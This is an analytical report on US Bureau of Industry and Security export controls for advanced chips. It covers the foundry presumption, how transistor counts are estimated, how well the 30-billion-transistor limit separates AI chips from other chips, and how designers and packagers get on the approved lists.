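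BIS's argument about dates is reasonable, since moving a requirement to another section doesn't show that an agency wanted to abandon it. The argument is harder to apply to the licence requirement for shipments to D:1 and D:4 countries. BIS imposed that requirement in October 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule too, but in the guidance it confirmed only the requirement based on headquarters. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as restoring licence requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5, which suggests the firm thought they had lapsed, at least in practice.

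The guidance settled less for foundries than for sellers of finished AI chips. If the presumption stood, an open order from a Chinese designer like Sophgo needed a licence because the customer was headquartered in China. BIS confirmed that it was still not enforcing the destination-based requirement for customers with no known D:5 or Macau connection. The presumption's effect was clear for declared Chinese customers but uncertain for possible front companies elsewhere.

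BIS itself seems to have regarded the presumption as still in force. In April 2026 it postponed stricter terms for authorized designers from 13 April to 31 December, to give companies more time to apply for approved status and the agency more time to process applications. It expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests for advisory opinions (the procedure for joining the lists) and 20 more approved designers.

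Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, nevertheless wrote to BIS in August asking it to enforce the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes his complaint that the May 2025 announcement had created "ambiguity". He asked whether foundries like TSMC could now send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the rule's checks. He pointed to Sophgo as an example of what such exports could lead to.

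The article mistakenly describes the May 2025 announcement as a decision not to enforce the foundry rule. The announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which is easy to confuse with the foundry rule because BIS published the two a day apart and tied them to the same licence requirement.

The TSMC investigation does not test the presumption either, because Huawei obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024, before foundries had to comply with Note 1. Any penalty would show how seriously the department takes a foundry's failure to identify its real customer under the older rules, but not whether BIS is willing to penalise a foundry for shipping a chip to a company outside China when the presumption has not been rebutted.

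### The presumption after the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, on 19 November 2026, and wrote that the rule had "never been enforced". However, BIS had told foundries in February 2025 that the worldwide requirement already applied to them. The two statements are compatible if BIS meant only that it had never taken action against anyone, but a foundry that applied for licences in early 2025 was complying with a real obligation.

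The presumption remained after the rescission. BIS kept Note 1 and barred designers in certain locations or with certain parent companies from using the transistor counts to rebut the presumption. It also kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, as Morrison Foerster notes.

A foundry that cannot rebut the presumption now needs a licence or an exception for chips going to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries covered by the restored requirements. It also needs one for the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, where US-headquartered companies are exempt. The same applies if the customer is headquartered or has its ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, or if the foundry knows that the chips will go to a data center covered by the new controls on remote access.

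Now that the worldwide requirement is gone, a sale to a German company in Germany would normally need no licence, even if the presumption stood. The Singaporean company's order for bare 7 nm dies is in the same position as in March 2025, because shipments to Singapore need a licence again. If the company's owners had set it up in a country outside all these groups, a Chinese parent would still trigger the requirement, but the foundry would first have to find out about the parent.

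## How the transistor count is calculated

To rebut the presumption with a transistor count, a foundry or packager needs one figure for the whole finished package, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the "aggregated approximated transistor count". This estimate usually requires only the process node and area of each die.

### The formula

For a single die, the calculation is:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

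Density is in transistors per square millimetre and area in square millimetres. The package total is the sum of these results for every advanced logic die inside:

package total = (density of die 1 × area of die 1) + (density of die 2 × area of die 2) + …

BIS defines density as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" per square millimetre at a given node. Density therefore depends on the manufacturing process, not the design. Two dies of the same size from the same process get the same count, even if one consists mostly of arithmetic units and the other mostly of radio circuits. BIS does not deduct processor cores that the designer has switched off.

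The definition is in Technical Note 1 to 3A090.a. It may be hard to find because the glossary entry that depends on it cites "Note 1" and the introduction to the rule cites "Note 2".

An invented package shows how the sum works. The densities are round numbers close to published estimates for these nodes.

| Part of the package | Process | Density (millions per mm²) | Area | Adds to the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
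| Processor die | 5 nm | 140 | 120 mm² | 16.8 billion |
| Input/output die | 7 nm | 90 | 80 mm² | 7.2 billion |
| Interface die | 28 nm, planar | not needed | 60 mm² | nothing |
| Memory dies | memory process | not needed | 200 mm² | nothing |
| Total | | | | 24.0 billion |

### Which dies count

The sum includes only dies that meet the definition of an applicable advanced logic chip, so it excludes the planar 28 nm die in the table, even though that is a logic die.

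Transistors in memory dies don't count. BIS gave no reason for excluding them, but if they counted, almost any processor packaged with its memory would be over the limit. Ordinary working memory (DRAM) uses one transistor to store each bit, so 8 gigabytes of it contain more than 64 billion transistors.

The transistor count includes memory on the logic die, because the formula uses the area of the whole die. This memory is the cache, a small, fast store for data the processor uses often.

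The definition is harder to apply to some dies between these two groups, such as the separate dies that some designers use for extra cache. These dies function as memory, but a foundry makes them on a logic production line with the same non-planar transistors as a processor. BIS doesn't say whether they count.

HBM raises a similar question. BIS's note on the HBM controls mentions memory permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface. If a foundry makes that logic chip with non-planar transistors, the definition, read literally, would include it in the count but not the memory stacked above it. These logic chips are small in area compared with a large processor, so including them would matter only for a package already close to the limit.

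### Where the density figure comes from

BIS did not publish a list of transistor densities or tell foundries which source to use. A foundry knows its own process well enough to supply a figure. Outsiders have a harder time because foundries tend to advertise density as an improvement on their previous process, and most absolute figures are analysts' estimates.

The table below shows the total logic area a package could contain before its estimated transistor count reached 30 billion (the basic limit) or 40 billion (the highest limit BIS has set). It uses rounded estimates for TSMC's processes.

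| Node | Approximate density (millions per mm²) | Area at 30 billion | Area at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 30 | 1,000 mm² | 1,333 mm² |
| 7 nm | 90 | 333 mm² | 444 mm² |
| 5 nm | 140 | 214 mm² | 286 mm² |
| 3 nm | 200 | 150 mm² | 200 mm² |

At 16 nm, a single-die chip is always under the limit, because reaching it would take a die of 1,000 square millimetres, which is larger than standard lithography equipment can print. At 3 nm, the quick calculation already puts a die of 150 square millimetres over the basic limit.

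These densities are approximate because a chip's actual density depends partly on which cells its designer uses. Engineers assemble most of a logic chip from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for small circuits such as a gate that combines two signals. A foundry usually offers several libraries of these cells for the same node. In a dense library, the cells are short and each transistor has few fins. In a fast library, the cells are taller and the transistors have more fins, so they carry more current and switch faster. The same number of transistors therefore takes up more area with the fast library.

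Analysts also have to decide which cells to measure. Intel promoted a common formula in 2017, which combines a simple gate (a NAND gate) with a larger cell that stores one bit (a flip-flop):

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

The weights are meant to reflect a typical mix of logic. A different mix or cell library gives a different density for the same process. Shilov (2026) reports in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* that imec, a Belgian research institute, expects cell size to become more important for density.

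Whether a chip passes can depend on which density estimate is used. Estimates for TSMC's 5 nm process have ranged from just under 140 million to just over 170 million transistors per square millimetre. A 200-square-millimetre die would have about 28 billion transistors at the lower density and 34 billion at the higher one.

BIS's wording favours the higher figure. If density means the number of transistors a process "can" fit in a square millimetre, the foundry should presumably assume the densest library, even if its customer used a faster, less dense one. But the definition doesn't mention libraries, so two foundries could read it differently in good faith.

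### The quick method and a phone processor

BIS gives foundries and packagers two ways to calculate the transistor count of each die. The quick method is to use the formula, which tends to overstate the count because no chip fills its whole area with cells at maximum density. Designers leave room for wiring, and circuits that handle radio signals or drive the chip's external connections use large transistors that hardly shrink from one node to the next.

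BIS treats this overestimate as a safety margin. If the inflated figure is below the limit, the foundry "can be confident" that the actual transistor count is too.

The XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes for the Chinese company Xiaomi on a 3 nm process, is a convenient test, because Xiaomi has announced both its area and its number of transistors. The die measures 109 square millimetres. With densities of 200 to 220 million per square millimetre, a reasonable range for TSMC's 3 nm processes, the quick method gives:

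- 109 × 200 million = 21.8 billion
- 109 × 220 million = 24.0 billion

Both are well below 30 billion. A die of this size would reach the limit only at a density of about 275 million transistors per square millimetre, so the uncertainty about density hardly matters here.

Xiaomi's own figure is 19 billion transistors, or about 174 million per square millimetre. The quick method therefore overstates the count by 15 to 26 percent. This error does not change how the rules treat a chip this size, but it would for a die of 160 square millimetres with the same actual density. That die would have just under 28 billion transistors, while the quick method would give at least 32 billion.

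The example now only illustrates the arithmetic. As a Chinese company, Xiaomi can't become an approved or authorized designer, so a transistor count was the only way for TSMC or a packager to rebut the presumption for its chips. According to 이, the November 2026 rule closed that route to designers headquartered in China, however small the chip.

The quick method could also give too low a count if a foundry applies a density based on gates and flip-flops to a die that is mostly cache. A cache repeats one tiny memory cell millions of times, and engineers put great effort into shrinking that cell, so a large cache can be denser than ordinary logic. BIS says the foundry can be confident in the result, but this is true only if the density used is the highest the process can reach for any kind of circuit.

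### Counting from the layout file

The layout method is for what BIS calls "edge cases". The foundry runs standard design-verification software on the GDS file. In a layout, a transistor appears wherever a gate crosses an active strip of silicon. The software counts these crossings, so the result reflects the design rather than a published transistor density.

Counting transistors is much easier than calculating performance from the same file, because the software doesn't have to recognise a multiplier or work out how fast it will run. The foundry may still need the customer's permission to analyse the file, but a customer whose chip exceeds the limit under the quick method has a good reason to give it.

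Even with the file, the transistor count depends on which structures qualify as transistors. BIS asks for "both active and passive" transistors without defining either word. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, pointed out in its comments on the rule that BIS gave no guidance on dummy transistors. These are non-functional structures that designers add so that etching and polishing work evenly across the wafer. The association asked BIS to exclude them explicitly.

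The request seems reasonable, since structures that exist only to reduce defects could push a design over the limit. But "passive" could easily cover dummy transistors, and a cautious foundry would count them until BIS says otherwise. A die with 29 billion working transistors and 2 billion dummies would exceed the limit only if the dummies were counted.

BIS also doesn't say what to do if the two methods put a chip on different sides of the limit. If the quick method gives 34 billion transistors and the layout gives 27 billion, the chip should pass, since the layout method is meant for such cases. It is less clear what happens if a cache-heavy die passes by the quick method but has too many transistors in its layout. The text lets the foundry choose either method, but a foundry that had already counted too many transistors would take a considerable risk by attesting to the lower estimate.

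### Two dies in one package

Red Flag 19 dealt poorly with customers who order a die under the limit and have a packager join two of them. Adding up the transistors on all the dies addresses this problem.

Suppose a designer orders a 5 nm die of 160 square millimetres. At 140 million transistors per square millimetre, the quick method gives 22.4 billion transistors. A package with one such die passes, but a package with two has 44.8 billion, which exceeds every limit BIS has set.

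The foundry then tries the layout method and finds 17 billion transistors on each die, so the total falls to 34 billion. That is still over 30 billion, so the package fails in 2026, although either die would pass by itself.

Counting the transistors in a chip made of several dies can require information from several companies. One foundry may make the processor die and another the input/output die, and each knows the density and area of its own part. The packager (OSAT) knows which dies go into the package and how many of each, but it doesn't generally have the layout files. BIS says the transistor count can be verified through "communication between foundry and OSAT". In practice, the foundries supply a figure for each die and the packager adds them up.

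If the designer is neither approved nor authorized and the foundry leaves the packaging to another company, the foundry needs the approved packager's attestation before it can ship the wafers. The final package doesn't exist at that point, so the packager attests to the package it plans to build. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that packagers cannot give an accurate attestation about a product they haven't received, and that packagers also need technical details from the foundry.

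The association asked BIS to drop the attestation for shipments to approved packagers. This would remove the awkward step, but nobody would have checked the total transistor count before the dies left the foundry. As a compromise, the packager could attest to the plan first and confirm the count after packaging, but neither the rule nor the association proposes this.

### The limits and their dates

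The basic limit of 30 billion transistors applies with or without HBM, while the higher limits of 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 apply only to packages without it. The count must be below the limit, so a package with exactly 30 billion fails the basic test.

BIS mentions no change to these figures in its summary of the November 2026 rule and still gives 30 billion transistors as the basic limit. If the figures are unchanged, the first increase takes effect on 1 January 2027.

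To use a higher limit, the foundry or packager has to attest that the package contains no HBM. The note on the presumption doesn't define HBM. Presumably memory counts as HBM if it exceeds the threshold in BIS's HBM controls, a bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standards. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3, so it is clearly HBM. Phone memory that delivers 77 gigabytes per second from a package of 160 square millimetres has a density of about 0.5, so it is not HBM.

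The limit depends on when a shipment is completed, not on when the customer ordered the chip or the foundry made it. The package with two dies and 34 billion transistors would therefore fail in 2026, pass in 2027 and pass again from 2029, provided it has no HBM. If it has HBM, it would never pass.

On a literal reading, the package would fail again in 2028, because BIS named no higher limit for that year. BIS leaves out 2028 in the introduction to the rule and in each paragraph of the note that mentions the limits, so the omission isn't a slip in a single paragraph. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's summary, repeats the two dates without commenting on the missing year.

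The gap could affect a product that is partway through production. A foundry might send the wafers to a packager in December 2027, when the limit is 35 billion transistors. If the packager ships the finished chips in January 2028, that is a separate export, and on the literal reading the same count no longer rebuts the presumption. A company planning such a product would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion before the end of 2027.

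### Why the limit rises

BIS did not explain the increases, but they are probably there because ordinary chips keep gaining transistors. A limit high enough to exempt phone and laptop processors in 2025 would cover more of them every year if it stayed the same. This would also explain why the limit does not increase for packages with HBM, which phones and laptops rarely use.

The increases look small beside the historical trend. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of Wikipedia's list of microprocessors, found that transistor counts have doubled about every 2.1 years since 1970. At that rate, a count of 30 billion transistors in 2025 would grow to about 111 billion in 2029. BIS's limit for packages without HBM rises by only a third over the same period.

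That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The list mixes very different products, and the trend fits recent chips much less closely than older ones. The Stochastic Parrot attributes the looser fit to the word "microprocessor" now covering more than one kind of product. Phone processors also have to stay small and cheap, so their counts may grow more slowly than those of the largest chips.

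At half the historical growth rate, transistor counts would double in a little over four years. A line of phone processors that started with the XRING O1's 19 billion transistors in 2025 would still reach 30 billion early in 2028, the year with no higher limit, and 40 billion around the end of 2029. Because the quick method overstates the count, the line would appear to cross both limits sooner under that method, and its designer would increasingly depend on the foundry to count transistors from the layout.

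## How well the transistor count separates AI chips from other chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no figures to support its claim that a product under the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. The claim is almost certainly right about how common AI chips are, since most products with fewer than 30 billion transistors are chips such as phone processors, modems and controllers. But a foundry also needs to know whether a customer could design a chip that small to meet the 3A090.a thresholds. Published specifications show that at least two companies had already built such chips before BIS wrote the rule.

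### What a chip uses its transistors for

Huawei's Ascend 910, a data-center processor from 2019, shows why transistor count and performance are related. According to TechInsights, it has 32 cores running at 1 gigahertz, each with 4,096 units that can perform one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. That is about 131,000 units, which gives a TPP of about 4,200. Each unit takes very roughly 10,000 transistors, so together they would need about 1.3 billion.

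The arithmetic units also need a constant supply of data, and designers keep as much of it as they can on the chip. On-chip memory normally uses six transistors per bit, so the Ascend 910's 84 megabytes would take about 4 billion transistors. The chip also needs control logic, circuits for other kinds of calculation, and connections to external memory and other chips.

A chip with a few hundred million transistors therefore can't come near the thresholds. But on this estimate, the multipliers and memory of the Ascend 910 account for only 5 or 6 billion transistors, far fewer than 30 billion.

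Performance also varies widely among chips with similar counts, partly because many chips use transistors for purposes other than arithmetic. AMD's EPYC 9654 server processor has 384 megabytes of shared cache, which takes about 19 billion transistors and performs no arithmetic. A network switch has memory that stores data packets and the tables used to decide where to send them, and a graphics processor has circuits for drawing images.

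Chips that concentrate on arithmetic also differ in how much processing performance they get from each transistor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* lists 15.3 billion transistors for Nvidia's P100 and 21.1 billion for its successor, the V100. The V100 has 38 percent more transistors but about six times the TPP (2,000 versus 340), mainly because Nvidia added tensor cores, which are blocks that multiply small grids of numbers in one step.

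Numerical precision also affects how much TPP a chip gets from its transistors. A multiplier's transistor count grows roughly with the square of its bit length, while TPP is speed multiplied by bit length. At the same clock speed, an 8-bit multiplier contributes half as much TPP as a 16-bit one but needs only about a quarter of the transistors. A designer who gives up 16-bit arithmetic can therefore get about twice the TPP from the same number of transistors. This trade-off suits chips for inference (running a trained model), which tolerates low precision better than training does.

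### Twelve chips under both tests

The table lists twelve chips in order of transistor count. The TPP figures use peak speeds without the speedup from skipping zeros, as BIS requires. The figures for the phone, laptop and server processors are rough estimates, because their makers don't publish a peak speed for every unit on the chip. All three are far below 1600. The table lists Nvidia's "4N" process as 5 nm.

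| Chip | Node | Logic area | Transistors (billions) | TPP | Performance density | In 3A090.a? | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD (car computer) | 14 nm | 260 mm² | 6.0 | 600 | 2.3 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Hanguang 800 (data-center AI) | 12 nm | 709 mm² | 17.0 | 6,600 | 9.3 | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Xiaomi XRING O1 (phone) | 3 nm | 109 mm² | 19.0 | about 500 | about 5 | No | Yes |
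| Nvidia V100 (data-center AI) | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 21.1 | 2,000 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| GroqChip (data-center AI) | 14 nm | 725 mm² | 26.8 | 6,000 | 8.3 | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Nvidia L4 (small inference card) | 5 nm | 294 mm² | 35.8 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 (gaming) | 5 nm | 294 mm² | 35.8 | 1,860 | 6.3 | **No** | **No** |
| Nvidia A100 (data-center AI) | 7 nm | 826 mm² | 54.2 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
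| Nvidia Quantum-2 (network switch) | 7 nm | not published | 57 | very low | very low | **No** | **No** |
| Nvidia H100 (data-center AI) | 5 nm | 814 mm² | 80 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | No |
| AMD EPYC 9654 (server) | 5 and 6 nm | 1,263 mm² | 90 | under 500 | under 0.4 | **No** | **No** |
| Apple M3 Max (laptop) | 3 nm | not published | 92 | under 1,000 | under 2 | **No** | **No** |

The transistor count misclassifies the six chips with verdicts in bold. The table is a poor guide to the error rate across the industry, because half its chips are AI chips for data centers, whereas foundries make far more designs for small, harmless chips. The test also works well for the largest AI chips. Nvidia's newer B200, for example, has 208 billion transistors in two dies, and no method of counting would bring that below the limit.

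#### AI chips that pass

The Hanguang 800 is the clearest counterexample to BIS's claim. Alibaba (2020) listed its peak speed as 825 trillion 8-bit operations per second and its die area as 709 square millimetres. Peddie (*Alibaba’s Hanguang 800*) and WikiChip (*Hanguang 800*) both give its transistor count as 17 billion. Its TPP is therefore about a third higher than the A100's, although it has less than a third as many transistors. It is also a data-center chip that TSMC made for a Chinese company, which is the sort of product the controls are meant to cover.

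The American company Groq took a similar approach. Groq (2024) describes a 14 nm processor that performs up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and ALCF's *System Overview* lists the same speed for the Groq machines at a US government laboratory. TechSpot gives 1,000 trillion for the chip at a higher clock speed, which would raise its TPP from 6,000 to 8,000 without changing the transistor count.

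Groq's chip has 230 megabytes of on-chip memory and doesn't need external memory to hold the model, so it has no HBM, the other physical feature BIS treats as a sign of an AI chip. The on-chip memory also makes the die unusually dense, at about 37 million transistors per square millimetre. A foundry that used the typical 16 nm density of 30 million would estimate about 22 billion transistors, when the chip actually has 26.8 billion. This quick method undercounts here, but the verdict is the same either way.

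The Alibaba and Groq chips both come from the oldest nodes that the presumption covers, where the quick method never puts a single die over the transistor limit. Yet each has a TPP well above 4800 with one die.

The V100 passes the transistor count and is also outside 3A090.a, so the two tests agree. But the performance thresholds themselves leave out chips used for major AI work, including the V100s on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

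#### Other chips that fail

Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, and AMD's server processor both have more transistors than an H100, though the AMD chip's TPP is about a thirtieth of the H100's. Nvidia has described its Quantum-2 switch as slightly bigger than the A100. All three would be over the limit even if BIS raised it to 50 billion.

The RTX 4070 and the L4 are harder to separate. Nvidia builds both from the same die design, so even a perfect transistor count would give the same result for both. They differ slightly in how much of the die is active and how fast it runs, but mainly in their memory, cooling and customers. The L4 falls under 3A090.a and the RTX 4070 does not, because the RTX 4070 is a gaming product with a TPP below 4800.

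These products cause little trouble in practice, because Apple, AMD and Nvidia are approved designers and can rebut the presumption with a datasheet. The errors matter for similar chips from designers who aren't approved.

The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS there was a "significant delta" between the limits and typical commercial chips. This claim is true of the phone and car chips in the table, but not of the laptop and server chips.

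#### Would a different limit work better?

No single limit would sort these chips correctly, because controlled and uncontrolled products alternate throughout the table. A limit of 15 billion would catch the Hanguang 800 and the GroqChip, but also Xiaomi's phone processor and the V100. Raising it to 50 billion would correctly clear the RTX 4070 but wrongly clear the L4, and would still catch the switch, server and laptop chips.

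BIS has scheduled an increase in the transistor limit that would put a chip like the L4 below it. The L4 uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, so the higher limits apply. Its 35.8 billion transistors exceed the 35 billion limit for 2027 but not the 40 billion limit that starts in 2029. A foundry would have to count the transistors from the layout, since the quick method gives about 41 billion. Nvidia wouldn't need the count, but another company that built a similar data-center chip could use the count to rebut the presumption.

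### Scaled-down versions of the A100 and H100

The Hanguang 800 and GroqChip are specialised designs, so BIS could regard them as exceptions. BIS would find it harder to dismiss a smaller version of an ordinary Nvidia processor as an exception. Even if no such chip exists, its transistor count and TPP can be estimated by assuming that both scale linearly with die area at the same clock speed. A die with a third of the area would then have a third of the transistors and a third of the TPP.

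An A100 reduced from 826 to 270 square millimetres keeps 32.7 percent of everything:

- TPP: 4,992 × 0.327 = about 1,630
- transistors: 54.2 billion × 0.327 = about 17.7 billion
- performance density: 1,630 ÷ 270 = about 6.0, the same as before

The chip just exceeds the lower pair of thresholds in 3A090.a (1600 and 5.92), but its transistor count is little more than half the limit.

The H100 gets more TPP from each transistor, so smaller versions of it still meet the thresholds. The last column of the next table assumes densities of about 90 million transistors per square millimetre at 7 nm and 140 million at 5 nm, as in the earlier discussion of the quick method.

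| Chip | Area | TPP | Performance density | Transistors, scaled | Transistors, quick method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 at 270 mm² | 270 mm² | 1,630 | 6.0 | 17.7 billion | 24 billion |
| H100 at TPP 4800 | 247 mm² | 4,800 | 19.4 | 24 billion | 35 billion |
| H100 at TPP 1600 | 82 mm² | 1,600 | 19.4 | 8 billion | 12 billion |

An H100 scaled down to a TPP of 4,800 would fail the quick method, and the foundry would have to count its transistors from the layout to clear it. If the designer made the die a little smaller, at 210 square millimetres, the chip would pass the quick method with a TPP of about 4,080, but its high performance density would still put it in 3A090.a.

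The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors from the presumption, arguing that they are unlikely to be used for training AI. An H100 scaled down to a TPP of 1600 would have only 8 billion, so it would be exempt. As a fallback, the association suggested exempting such chips only if they have no HBM or equivalent capability, such as a die-to-die connection. The most useful scaled-down versions would then lose the exemption, but a small accelerator with ordinary graphics memory might still qualify.

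#### What linear scaling leaves out

Some parts of a processor don't shrink with the rest. A smaller A100 would still need a connection to the host computer and some central control logic. If these parts took up 50 square millimetres in both versions, the 270-square-millimetre chip would have only 220 square millimetres for everything else, compared with 776 in the original. Its TPP would fall to about 1,415, which would take it out of 3A090.a.

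Another omission, that of spare processing blocks, works in the opposite direction. TechPowerUp lists 128 processing blocks on the A100's die, but *The A100 Datacenter GPU and Ampere Architecture*, Nvidia's conference paper on the chip, gives 108 for the product. Manufacturers leave blocks switched off so that they can sell dies with defects. A smaller die is less likely to have a defect and so needs fewer spares. If every block worked, then even with 50 square millimetres of fixed parts, the same 270-square-millimetre chip would have a TPP of about 1,680 and a performance density of 6.2, so it would fall under 3A090.a again.

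The A100 example is too close to the thresholds to prove much by itself. The H100 example is much stronger evidence because the chip's performance density is more than three times the figure in 3A090.a. Even if the 247-square-millimetre version lost half its TPP because the design scaled poorly, it would still have a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 9.7. A designer would need access to a 5 nm process and considerable skill to match Nvidia's efficiency, but would not need to exceed it.

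### How much the errors matter

BIS could defend the test by pointing out that a low transistor count doesn't clear a chip the foundry knows exceeds the performance thresholds. Alibaba presented the Hanguang 800's speed at a public conference, so a foundry that received an order for that chip today could hardly claim ignorance.

This defence is right about the law, but it depends on the foundry finding out how fast the chip is. Peddie notes that Alibaba used the Hanguang 800 only in its own cloud and did not sell it. A company that designs a chip for its own use has no need to advertise its speed in a sales brochure or conference talk. The defence works best with customers who are open about their chips, and they are the least likely to be hiding an AI chip.

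이 reports that the November 2026 rule stopped Chinese designers from relying on the transistor count, so Alibaba could no longer use it. The rule removes the most worrying users of the test but doesn't make the test more accurate for everyone else.

BIS could also argue that small chips are a poor substitute for large ones. Matching the TPP of one H100 would take about ten of the scaled A100s. Each would need its own package, memory and place on a circuit board, and the chips would have to exchange data over links that are slower and use more energy than the wiring inside a die. Training a large model involves exchanging a lot of data this way.

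For large models, TPP overstates how well GroqChips could replace H100s, because each GroqChip has so little memory. The 72 GroqChips in ALCF's rack have a combined TPP equal to about 27 H100s, but their on-chip memory adds up to less than 17 gigabytes, while a single H100 usually comes with 80 gigabytes of HBM. Holding a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than 300 GroqChips.

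In its January 2026 policy on exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) sorts finished chips by both TPP and memory bandwidth, so it seems to accept that TPP alone doesn't capture a chip's usefulness. A transistor count measures neither TPP nor memory bandwidth.

The cost of combining chips is a weaker argument for products close to the limit. A package with just under 30 billion transistors and the H100's efficiency would have a TPP of about 5,900, so three of them would slightly exceed the TPP of one H100. A buyer who can't legally get an H100 might well accept using three packages instead. The performance-density threshold also exists to cover small, efficient chips, so BIS can't easily argue that such chips are harmless.

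Missing an AI chip is also worse than flagging a switch or a server processor by mistake. After a false alarm, the designer can seek approved status or the foundry can apply for a licence, so the harm is mostly delay and expense. When an AI chip is missed, the foundry may ship large numbers before anyone notices, as happened with the dies that reached Huawei. That would justify a low transistor limit even if it caused many false alarms.

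BIS set the limit between the phone processors of 2025, at around 20 billion transistors, and the smallest of Nvidia's recent data-center chips, at around 36 billion. That is reasonable for a limit meant to exempt phone processors and stop ordinary GPUs. But it only loosely restricts a package's computing power, which also depends on the design. At the Hanguang 800's ratio of TPP to transistors, a package just under the limit would have a TPP of more than 11,000, over twice the A100's.

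## How designers and packagers become trusted

A datasheet from an approved or authorized designer rebuts the presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a if it shows that the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density are outside that category, regardless of its transistor count. A foundry can ship Apple's M3 Max, AMD's EPYC 9654 and Nvidia's Quantum-2 switch as ordinary chips only because it may rely on their designers' datasheets.

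Approved packagers can attest only to a chip's transistor count, but they can do this for other companies' chips, so their status mostly benefits their customers.

| | Approved designer | Authorized designer | Approved packager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of US agencies | Nobody in advance; the designer has to meet set criteria | A committee of US agencies |
| What it can attest to | TPP and performance density | TPP and performance density | Transistor count of the packages it assembles |
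| How long the status lasts | Until BIS removes the company | Until 31 December 2026, then for 180 days tied to an application | Until BIS removes the company |
| Routine reports to BIS | None | Quarterly, through the foundry | None |

### The first lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named 33 designers and 24 packagers in January 2025. Intel and IBM are on both lists, so the lists cover 55 companies, none of which had to apply. To choose the packagers, BIS began with companies that already worked on advanced logic chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries, then vetted each one using public and government information.

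Of the 33 designers, 26 are American companies or American subsidiaries. The other seven are Infineon, NXP and Nokia from Europe, MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, and Mitsubishi and Sony from Japan. Many are chip companies, but Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design processors largely for their own data centers, and BAE Systems, Boeing, L3Harris and Raytheon are defence contractors. The list also includes the smaller AI-chip company Cerebras, founded in 2015, but not its rival Groq.

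Block, probably the least expected name on the list, is best known for its payment services, Square and Cash App, but it also designs bitcoin-mining chips. Miners want the newest nodes because their profit depends on how much electricity each calculation uses, so the presumption covers their chips. A mining chip repeats a hash function, which scrambles data and needs no multiply-accumulate units, so its TPP should be close to zero. BIS didn't explain why it chose Block, but after the Sophgo affair a foundry might well be nervous about an unknown customer who orders a die full of identical processing units and says it is for mining.

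The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* (2025) lists approved designers by name only, without giving addresses or mentioning subsidiaries. The list must cover some subsidiaries to be useful, because it names Alphabet, whose processors come from Google. "Mitsubishi Group" is harder to interpret because it is a loose association of separately run companies, including a bank and a trading house. A foundry would presumably accept an attestation from Mitsubishi Electric, but it would have to guess whether a minor affiliate is covered.

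The packager list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*, includes foundries, large packaging companies such as Amkor and ASE, and small specialists such as Brazil's HT Micron. It also includes Ardentec, Doosan Tesna and KESM, which are mainly testing companies. Approval may be of little use to them, because Note 1 requires the approved company to package the chip, not just test it.

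The list of approved packagers omits Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. STATS ChipPAC, for example, is based in Singapore but is ineligible because the Chinese packager JCET owns it.

### How a company applies

Any other company applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, which is ordinarily a written answer to a question about the export rules. The company must have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so. BIS reasoned that a company with no such work or plans would have no chip specifications to attest to.

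Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't apply. BIS fears they would face "significant pressure" to give foundries false information to get restricted chips made. Companies from anywhere else, such as Israel or Singapore, can apply.

A company that designs only car or phone chips can almost certainly apply to join the approved-designer list. Such companies need the list most, because their products are not AI chips, but one sentence in the introduction to the 2025 foundry rule could discourage them. There, BIS describes an applicant as a designer "with plans to produce" a 3A090.a chip, which would exclude them if read strictly. BIS's account of the eligibility section has no such condition, and the first list includes Realtek, known for its audio and networking chips.

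The application is mostly about the company. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*, the candidate must give every name under which it does business and a full physical address, not just a post office box. It must also disclose its ownership, explain how it will keep records, and certify that it will comply with the rules for listed companies. These requirements resemble those for Validated End-Users, foreign companies that BIS allows to receive certain controlled goods without individual licences. Ownership and address details help identify shell companies. BIS's summary of the required information doesn't mention chip designs or test results.

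The application then goes to the End-User Review Committee, which brings together the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes others. The committee follows the Validated End-User procedure, under which it takes a unanimous vote to add a company but only a majority to remove one. It considers:

- whether the applicant has engaged only in appropriate end uses and has complied with US export controls;
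- whether it can meet the obligations of a listed company;
- its relationships with US and foreign companies;
- its ability to prevent the misuse and diversion of computing resources;
- the export controls of its home country, and that country's support for international control arrangements.

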